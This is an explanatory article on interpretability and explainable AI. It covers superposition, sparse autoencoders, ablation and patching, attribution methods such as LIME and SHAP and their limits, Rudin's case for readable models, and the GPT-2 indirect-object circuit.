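# Explaining opaque AI systems, and using AI to do the explaining

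## What does it mean to explain an AI system?

Explaining an AI system means describing, in terms a person can follow, how the system works or why it produced a particular output. This research goes by two overlapping names, explainable AI and interpretability. Most of it concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI systems now write a growing share of the explanations.

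### Why a trained network is opaque

Some older AI systems were easy to explain because engineers had written their rules by hand. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. A neural network has no hand-written rules to list. Its developers choose a design and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network performs well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that developers specify the learning process but not what the model learns.

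Anyone who has a network's parameters can read them all and repeat any calculation the network makes. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a short account of research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but they do not know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. This makes it hard to diagnose and repair faults, or to certify that a model is safe.

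Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the researcher to a programmer trying to reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability.

### One sentence inside a language model

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. After "The secretaries near the cars", a good prediction is "have" rather than "has", because the verb agrees with the subject, "secretaries", and not with the nearer noun, "cars". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses test sentences of this type.

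The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and passes the five lists through a series of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as a token.

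In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. First, attention heads work in parallel to move information from one token to another. For example, a head could copy the fact that the subject is plural from "secretaries" to "cars", the last token, where the model predicts the verb. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which contains the neurons, then processes each token separately. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

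Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which all later layers read. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the total after layer n is:

h(n) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(n) + MLP(n)]

where h(0) stands for the embeddings. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "have" should come out ahead of "has".

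Because the total is a plain sum, an investigator can work out what each head or MLP added to it. But each contribution is hard to interpret because it is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and none is labelled with a meaning such as "plural". The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

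Individual neurons are the obvious place to look for labels. If a neuron became active only at plural subjects, and altering it always changed the verb, a researcher could name it. Some neurons do behave like this, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

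The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of possible activations that represents one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs (80% sparsity), they kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

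Directions in a pentagon overlap, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once and a nonlinear function filters out the small errors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of the variation in both, whereas a purely linear decoder always leaves at least half of it unexplained. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have far more room than the plane.

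Superposition is not the only reason neurons can have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which excludes superposition, and still found such neurons. They use a small calculation to explain how this can happen. Suppose each input contains one of four equally frequent features, A, B, C or D, each feature is followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

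- If the neuron fires for A alone, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens in all other cases. The average loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. A designer who simply builds a network without room for superposition should not expect readable neurons.

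### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing after the fact. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and b is a constant. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths and sets negative ones to zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input. Without it, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, and the result would be no easier to read than the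 original.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They found separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text, most of which can't be seen by looking at individual neurons. A human rater found the features considerably easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

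Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. In the same study it ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and a larger dictionary divides the same activations more finely. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a network really consists of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers impose afterwards. Arora and colleagues also list practical faults. The reconstruction is never exact, the part it misses has no interpretation, and one feature may split into several or absorb part of another.

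They also compared circuits, which are sets of connected network parts that together carry out one task, in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model published by Meta. For the choice between "have" and "has", circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features, provided the neurons were measured inside the MLP and not at its output. This weakens the case for always training an SAE first. But the finding only concerns how few parts a task needs, and each part may still have other meanings in other texts.

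### Causal intervention

An activation can contain information that the network never uses, so researchers find out what a part does by changing its value and observing how the output changes. According to Anthropic's account, neuroscientists would envy the ability to record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and repeat the experiment on any input. Three forms of intervention are common.

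**Removing a part (ablation).** The crude way is to set its value to zero. But zero may be a value that the part never takes in normal use, in which case later layers receive an input unlike any they met in training. Mean ablation avoids some of this by substituting the part's average value over a set of texts. Arora and colleagues use it to grade a circuit. They leave the circuit alone, replace everything outside it with averages, and measure the gap between the score of the right verb and the score of the wrong one. Then:

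faithfulness = (gap with circuit only − gap with everything ablated) / (gap of whole model − gap with everything ablated)

A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, and the ideal result is 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both tests, averaged over four types of sentence.

In **patching**, the investigator runs the model on "The secretaries near the cars" and again on "The secretary near the cars", then copies the value of one part from the second run into the first. If the model is now more likely to continue with "has" than "have", that part carries information about the number of the subject. In a variant called causal tracing, researchers add noise to the activations until the model no longer produces a fact it normally gets right, then restore the original values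 in one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a finding that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris. They warn that the MLP may be one of several routes to the answer, and that the experiment does not show whether it would be enough by itself. The same warning applies to most results of this kind.

**Steering** means increasing or decreasing a value, or adding a feature's direction to the activation, to push behaviour one way. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require a model to get from a city to its state and then to the state capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step and changed the model's answer by changing them. Other researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be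 the only way the model represents refusal.

Intervening on a part of an AI system gives the best available evidence that the part matters, but only for the inputs tested. When one part is disabled, others sometimes take over its work (researchers call this the hydra effect), so a part may look unimportant when it is merely replaceable.

### Explainability, interpretability and explicability

Many authors treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, but a 2020 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC separates them. It defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works, and explainability as the level of understanding of how a system came to a given result. On these definitions, the discovery that a certain attention head moves the subject's grammatical number to the end of a phrase belongs to interpretability, while the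 reason a particular applicant did not get a loan belongs to explainability.

Explicability is an ethical principle. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compares six prominent sets of AI principles, a total of 47 principles. Much of the material fits under four headings from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. All six sets also include a demand that these headings don't cover, under names such as transparency, intelligibility and accountability. Floridi and Cowls call it explicability and define it as a combination of intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

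They treat this fifth principle as a condition for the other four. Nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does, or remedy an injustice without knowing whom to hold accountable. Because the principle joins the two questions, a company that publishes a correct description of its model but does not say who is responsible for the model's mistakes has met half of the requirement.

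### Who wants what explained

Floridi and Cowls distinguish intelligibility for experts, such as engineers, from intelligibility for non-experts, such as patients or customers. In practice, needs also differ within each group.

For example, a bank's AI system might turn down a loan applicant who has a steady income and no debts.

The developer wants to know what inside the system produced the refusal and what change to the training would prevent it. Internal detail is useful here because the developer can act on it. An auditor has to judge the system as a whole, including how it handles cases nobody has tried. For instance, the auditor may need to know whether it uses an applicant's address as a stand-in for ethnic origin. Behavioural tests can reveal such a fault if they happen to trigger it, but they can't show that it is absent. Barez and colleagues make the same point about capabilities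 in general. The auditor also needs evidence that does not rely on the developer's word.

The applicant has little use for any of this. She wants to know which facts about her led to the decision, whether they were correct, what she could change before applying again and who she can complain to. She wants to know this whether or not the law where she lives entitles her to an answer. A single accurate sentence might satisfy her but would be almost useless to the developer.

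### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The two often go together, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

In a case from 2017, an image-recognition system had learned to identify pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. Suppose someone asks why it labelled one of these pictures "horse" and is told that the animal has a mane, a long head and hooves. This explanation is plausible because all three are visible in the picture, but it is wrong about how the system chose the label. A faithful explanation would mention the tag, which many readers would find odd.

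To expose the error, an investigator has to separate the horse from the tag, for example by covering the tag or adding it to a picture of a car. This is another causal intervention, here on the input. More pictures of the same kind would not help, because the horse and the tag appear together in them and both explanations predict the same label. A poll of readers, even a large one, measures only how plausible an explanation is.

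The same gap exists for explanations of internal parts. Shi and colleagues note that a feature may be described well in words even though the network doesn't use it. They also report that SAEs whose feature directions were kept close to their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common measures. A good score for descriptions is therefore weak evidence about the network's computation. They propose a scale of claims on which the lower levels require only that information is present in an activation. For claims near the top, a researcher must intervene on the feature and measure the change in behaviour.

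Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that people have no name for. Any description of such a concept in ordinary language will be approximate, even if the explainer makes no mistake.

### Three roles for an AI

Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 131,072 features, for a network with a single layer. Examining that many features by hand is laborious, which is one reason researchers turned to AI systems, which can take part in three ways.

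An AI can explain another model, called the target model. It receives data about the target, such as the texts on which a feature is most active, and writes a description. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2023 for the features of their small transformer, and a third model tested each description by using it to predict when the feature would be active.

An AI can also conduct the experiments, choosing which part of the target to ablate, patch or steer, running the test, interpreting the result and deciding what to try next. A language model in this role is called an interpretability agent.

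Finally, an AI can explain itself, making it both the target and the explainer. Barez and colleagues call this introspective interpretability and list it as a separate research orientation from automated interpretability, which uses AI to speed up discovery. A familiar example is a chatbot that gives reasons for its answer, which can be fluent without being accurate.

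## How much do methods that score a model's inputs explain?

Feature attribution is the most widely used way to explain a single decision by an AI system. It scores each part of the input by how much that part raised or lowered the output. Here, "feature" means a piece of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word or a pixel, and not a direction in activation space. Some methods change the input and observe the output, so they work on any model. Others need access to the network itself because they use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes.

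### LIME: a simple model around one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Suppose a classifier has decided that a message in an online newsgroup is about atheism. LIME makes many copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weights of the linear model are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

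L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π is the weight for closeness, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ω limits the number of words in the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen in training. Unlike the accuracy figure, the explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

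LIME scores only the parts of an input that the user chooses to switch on and off. If a model labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tone, scoring patches of the picture won't explain the label. The linear model that LIME fits may also approximate the original model poorly, even on inputs close to the one being explained. The software can measure the error of the fit, so users can check for this.

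### SHAP: sharing out the credit

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a bank's model outputs the probability that the bank will approve a loan, and the applicant has a good income and little debt. The model gives 0.2 with no information about her, 0.5 with her income only, 0.3 with her debt only and 0.8 with both. SHAP applies the rule to divide the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 between income and debt.

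The answer depends on the order in which the model learns the two facts. If income comes first, it adds 0.3. If it comes second, it adds 0.5. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. f(S) is the output when the model knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always ½:

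- income: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4
- debt: ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2

The two scores add up to the whole change of 0.6.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of this additive form, and that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus the starting value must add up to the output. An absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall. LIME's usual weights can break the first or third condition. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the same kind of linear fit yield Shapley values, and called this version Kernel SHAP.

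In practice, the scores rely on two approximations. First, most models cannot run with an input missing, so the output "with income only" is an average over many possible debts, usually those of other applicants. For simplicity, this average commonly treats income and debt as independent, so it may include combinations that no real applicant has. Second, the software usually samples the sets of inputs, because their number doubles with every added input and passes a million at twenty inputs.

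Even exact scores can hide interactions between inputs. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.3 and debt alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.6. The Shapley rule splits the extra 0.2 equally, so income scores 0.4 and debt scores 0.2. A second model that gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 in the same four situations has no interaction between its inputs, yet it gets the same scores, so the explanation can't distinguish the two models.

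### Image explanations and random weights

For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, a picture in which the important pixels stand out. Many of these maps look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether they depended on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers, including the large network Inception v3, with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

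Randomising the network's layers changed the scores from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. The scores from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change however many layers were random. Neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and for gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. With both methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores, with plus and minus signs included, fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the image itself, so its shape remains visible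 whatever the network computes.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, scoring more than 95% on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. The maps from Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no model or training, produces similar pictures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, with experiments showing that the outcome depends on the task. If an image holds two objects and only one determines the label, a map can highlight the right object or the wrong one, which is not possible with a single centred object. On such tasks, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the modified test. So a failure on ordinary pictures does not prove that a method is useless everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues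 also concluded that a map's appearance is poor evidence of its faithfulness, and that conclusion still holds. Researchers have since used random networks to test the labels that language models write for SAE features.

A map that does depend on the network may still explain little. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why the same picture might show a transverse flute. Both maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses it.

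### When two methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant described a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

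The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tables, news text and images. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two methods put in the same position. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

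The figures for tabular data can overstate how much the methods agree when there are few inputs. One data set, about criminal defendants, had only seven inputs, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three, so even two random rankings would seem to agree on most of the important inputs. The methods disagreed more on credit data, which had twenty inputs.

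Two methods can rank the inputs differently and both be correct, so disagreement alone does not show that either is wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to this applicant's income, whereas SHAP compares her with an average applicant. Few people consider this difference when choosing a method. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed that practitioners either relied on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

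One response is to train models so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations as a training goal, and developers can adjust how much agreement they get. This makes the explanations less frustrating for users, but it does not by itself show that they are faithful, since two methods that agree can both be misleading.

### What a score cannot tell the applicant

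The refused applicant wants to know what to change, and an auditor may want to know whether the model reacts to her address. Both questions are about what the model would do if one input were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot, in general, answer such questions.

For example, suppose a model uses only income, and outputs 0.2 for applicants who earn less than £30,000 and 0.8 for the rest. If half the applicants are in each group, the average output is 0.5, and SHAP gives an applicant who earns £50,000 a score of +0.3 for income. But earning £5,000 more or less would not change her output. The score reflects how far her output is from the average, not the effect of a change near her own income.

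The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for some comparison group. Linear means that if the model is a plain sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get alone. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether the approval probability rises or falls with income near this applicant. Let a be the chance of a correct answer if it rises and b the chance if it falls, each for the least favourable model. Then:

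a + b ≤ 1

A coin flip does equally well, with ½ for each. The proof works because a flexible model can behave one way near the applicant and very differently for people with very different incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore give income any score they like by adjusting the model far from the applicant, without changing how it behaves nearby. Gradients avoid this problem if the change in question is small enough, because they do not use a comparison group.

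A worst-case result may not apply to ordinary trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images.

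Their alternative is to run the model on many changed versions of the case and compare the results. For instance, an auditor might ask whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. This takes more computation than a SHAP plot, but it answers the auditor's question.

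Another result concerns rankings of inputs that must stay the same when a model is retrained. If income and rent rise and fall together, one model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on rent, so a ranking that is faithful to the first model is wrong for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concludes that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated in this way ("complete" here describes the ranking, not the sum of the scores). The result doesn't apply to a description of one fixed model, but a bank that retrains its model every month may give the same applicant a different main reason each time, even if the model's accuracy doesn't change.

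### Scoring the words of a prompt

With large language models, the inputs to score are the tokens or sentences of a prompt, and the output is a whole text. The older methods still broadly apply. Occlusion, for example, masks a token and measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods of this kind on six models. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to a word that is either present or absent, because it concerns inputs with many possible values. An investigator can delete the word and observe the effect. But it is hard to test every combination of words, because a prompt of 100 words has about 10³⁰ subsets.

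*TokenShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed for exact Shapley values by using a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar passages. The values are exact for the nearest-neighbour model, so their usefulness depends on how well it matches the language model. *llmSHAP* (2025) addresses randomness in language models, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the software stores and reuses the first answer for each subset of the input, the Shapley conditions hold, but users may think the model is more predictable than it is. Sampling several answers for each subset gives steadier estimates of the average but requires more runs.

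*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more favourable. It applies Shapley values to language models that read financial text and proves that the scores respect several principles drawn from finance, though it names the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. Such proofs establish that the scores divide credit among the inputs in an orderly way, but this can still hide how the inputs combine, as with the two loan models.

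Researchers usually test the scores for a prompt by deleting words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes two versions of this test. The first replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and the probability of the correct next token should drop sharply if the scores are accurate. The second does the same to all the other tokens, and the probability should not fall much. Zeroed embeddings are inputs that may never have appeared in the model's training.

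Some of the tests can also be misleading, because a token's score sets the probability that it stays in the prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the prompt, and may look more faithful for that reason alone. A fair comparison has to keep the same amount of text for each method.

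A sentence in the prompt may match the answer perfectly even though the model would have written the same answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the chosen sentences resemble the right source and whether they influenced the text. In its tests on biographies, deleting sentences was a limited way to detect influence, because models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training.

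Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, so a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence through these steps instead of linking the answer directly to the prompt. This approach was more faithful in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, on two sets of questions with two models of 8 billion parameters. The average gain on mathematical problems was 16%. These figures show improvement over a simpler method and do not measure how much of the model's reasoning the scores capture.

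### Models simple enough to read

Rudin concludes from the weaknesses of such explanations that high-stakes decisions should not depend on them, and that developers should instead use models that people can read. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

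An approximation may also agree with the original model for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The approximation used race as an input, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The approximation would then predict COMPAS's scores well but misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them.

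This argument works best against explanations that imitate a model, as LIME's do, and is weaker against a narrow claim that someone has checked. If a bank reruns its model with $1,000 less debt and the answer changes to yes, then it is true that the smaller debt would have changed the model's answer, although this covers very little of the model's behavior. Rudin considers such statements insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help a judge or loan officer take account of facts the model never received.

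Her best-known evidence that simple models need not be less accurate is a set of rules found by a learning algorithm called CORELS:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

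On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had rates of correct and incorrect predictions similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. With that many entries, more than half of all questionnaires would contain an error if clerks mistyped 1% of entries.

CORELS looks for the set of rules that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to improve accuracy by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best set is computationally hard, and Rudin accepts that readable models often take more work and expertise to build.

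Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. So the fact that three rules predict as well as COMPAS does not show that they can match a neural network. For that, she points to other studies of reoffending, in which readable models and standard machine-learning methods were about equally accurate. She also cites her work on New York's power grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the model helped her team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

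In an interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin gives a theoretical reason why simple models can perform about as well as complex ones. Many data sets allow a large number of different models that are about equally good, which she calls the Rashomon set. When outcomes are noisy, as with loans or reoffending, the data cannot distinguish the complex models from the simple ones, and the set is likely to include a simple one. *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, a thesis from Duke University, likewise finds that noisier data tend to leave a larger share of models in this set. Having many good models makes a single ranking of inputs unstable, but it also makes it likely that one of those models is readable.

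This evidence supports Rudin's claim for data in tables, where each column already means something and the outcomes are noisy. In 2018, she proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Either rule could apply to loan decisions today.

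Neither would settle much for a chatbot or a coding assistant, because nobody has a readable model that can do the same work. Rudin says in the interview that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", and she thinks researchers do not yet know what "interpretable" would mean for such systems. She also accepts opaque models where mistakes matter little or where a person can check and correct the output, such as the outline of an organ in a medical scan.

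Some researchers are trying to build language models with interpretability in mind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of specified changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for those changes, for example by including prompts with masked words. The second condition addresses the problem that deletion tests give a model unnatural inputs. The changes can also apply to variables inside the model that stand for concepts. Scores for a model that met both conditions would be more trustworthy, but nobody could read the model from beginning to end the way a judge can read the rules for predicting arrest.

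## How far have researchers got by taking networks apart by hand?

Chatbots have no readable substitute, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability have to work on existing networks. They began with small models and narrow tasks.

### One circuit in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56. The researchers then looked for the attention heads that produce this gap.

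GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The circuit contains 26 of them, in seven groups. Together they find the names in the sentence, rule out any name that appears twice and output the one that is left.

To find the heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a form of patching they developed called path patching. In ordinary patching, a changed value affects every later part of the network. They instead took one head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and let it reach only a chosen later part, without passing through other heads on the way. If the gap between the two names shrank, the head normally gives that part useful information.

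Three heads near the end of the network, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, had a large positive effect on the output. From the last word, "to", they directed 59% of their attention to "Mary" on average. The researchers also calculated what these heads would output if they attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, instead lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes.

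The name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because of four heads in earlier layers, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). At the word "to", these heads attend to the second "John". When the researchers patched the route from all four to the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads provide two signals, one for the name to avoid and a more important one for that name's position in the sentence.

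The position comes from heads that are active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there straight to the first "John". Induction heads work less directly. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads use this information to find "went" when "John" appears again. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated sequences, but here they help mark a name as a repeat. Altering only the position signal in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the gap by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

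Wang and colleagues found the seventh group when they removed all the name movers to check for parts they had missed. The gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. The backups may result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with spare parts.

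### How complete is the explanation?

When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the gap. But a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads scored about as high, so a high score does not show that an explanation includes everything the model uses.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They remove the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compare the average gaps, F, that remain:

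incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

A circuit might include only one of a model's two separate routes to the answer. Removing that route from both the circuit and the model would then break the circuit but not the model, and the difference between them would be large. For the 26 heads, the difference was small when the removed set, K, was random or a whole group. The circuit failed the hardest test, in which the researchers searched for the most damaging sets and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning.

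The explanation also leaves out most of what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing them all left the model unable to do the task.

The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. If the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating "Mary" should make errors more likely. They tested passages with an extra mention of Mary, for example by adding "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model scored "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary sentences. With an extra "John" there instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

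In a brief look at GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model, researchers also found a few heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. The task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study sparse features, partly because researchers can compare the results with the known circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 can describe that circuit when asked, so an AI agent that seems to discover it may be relying on memory.

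### Attribution graphs

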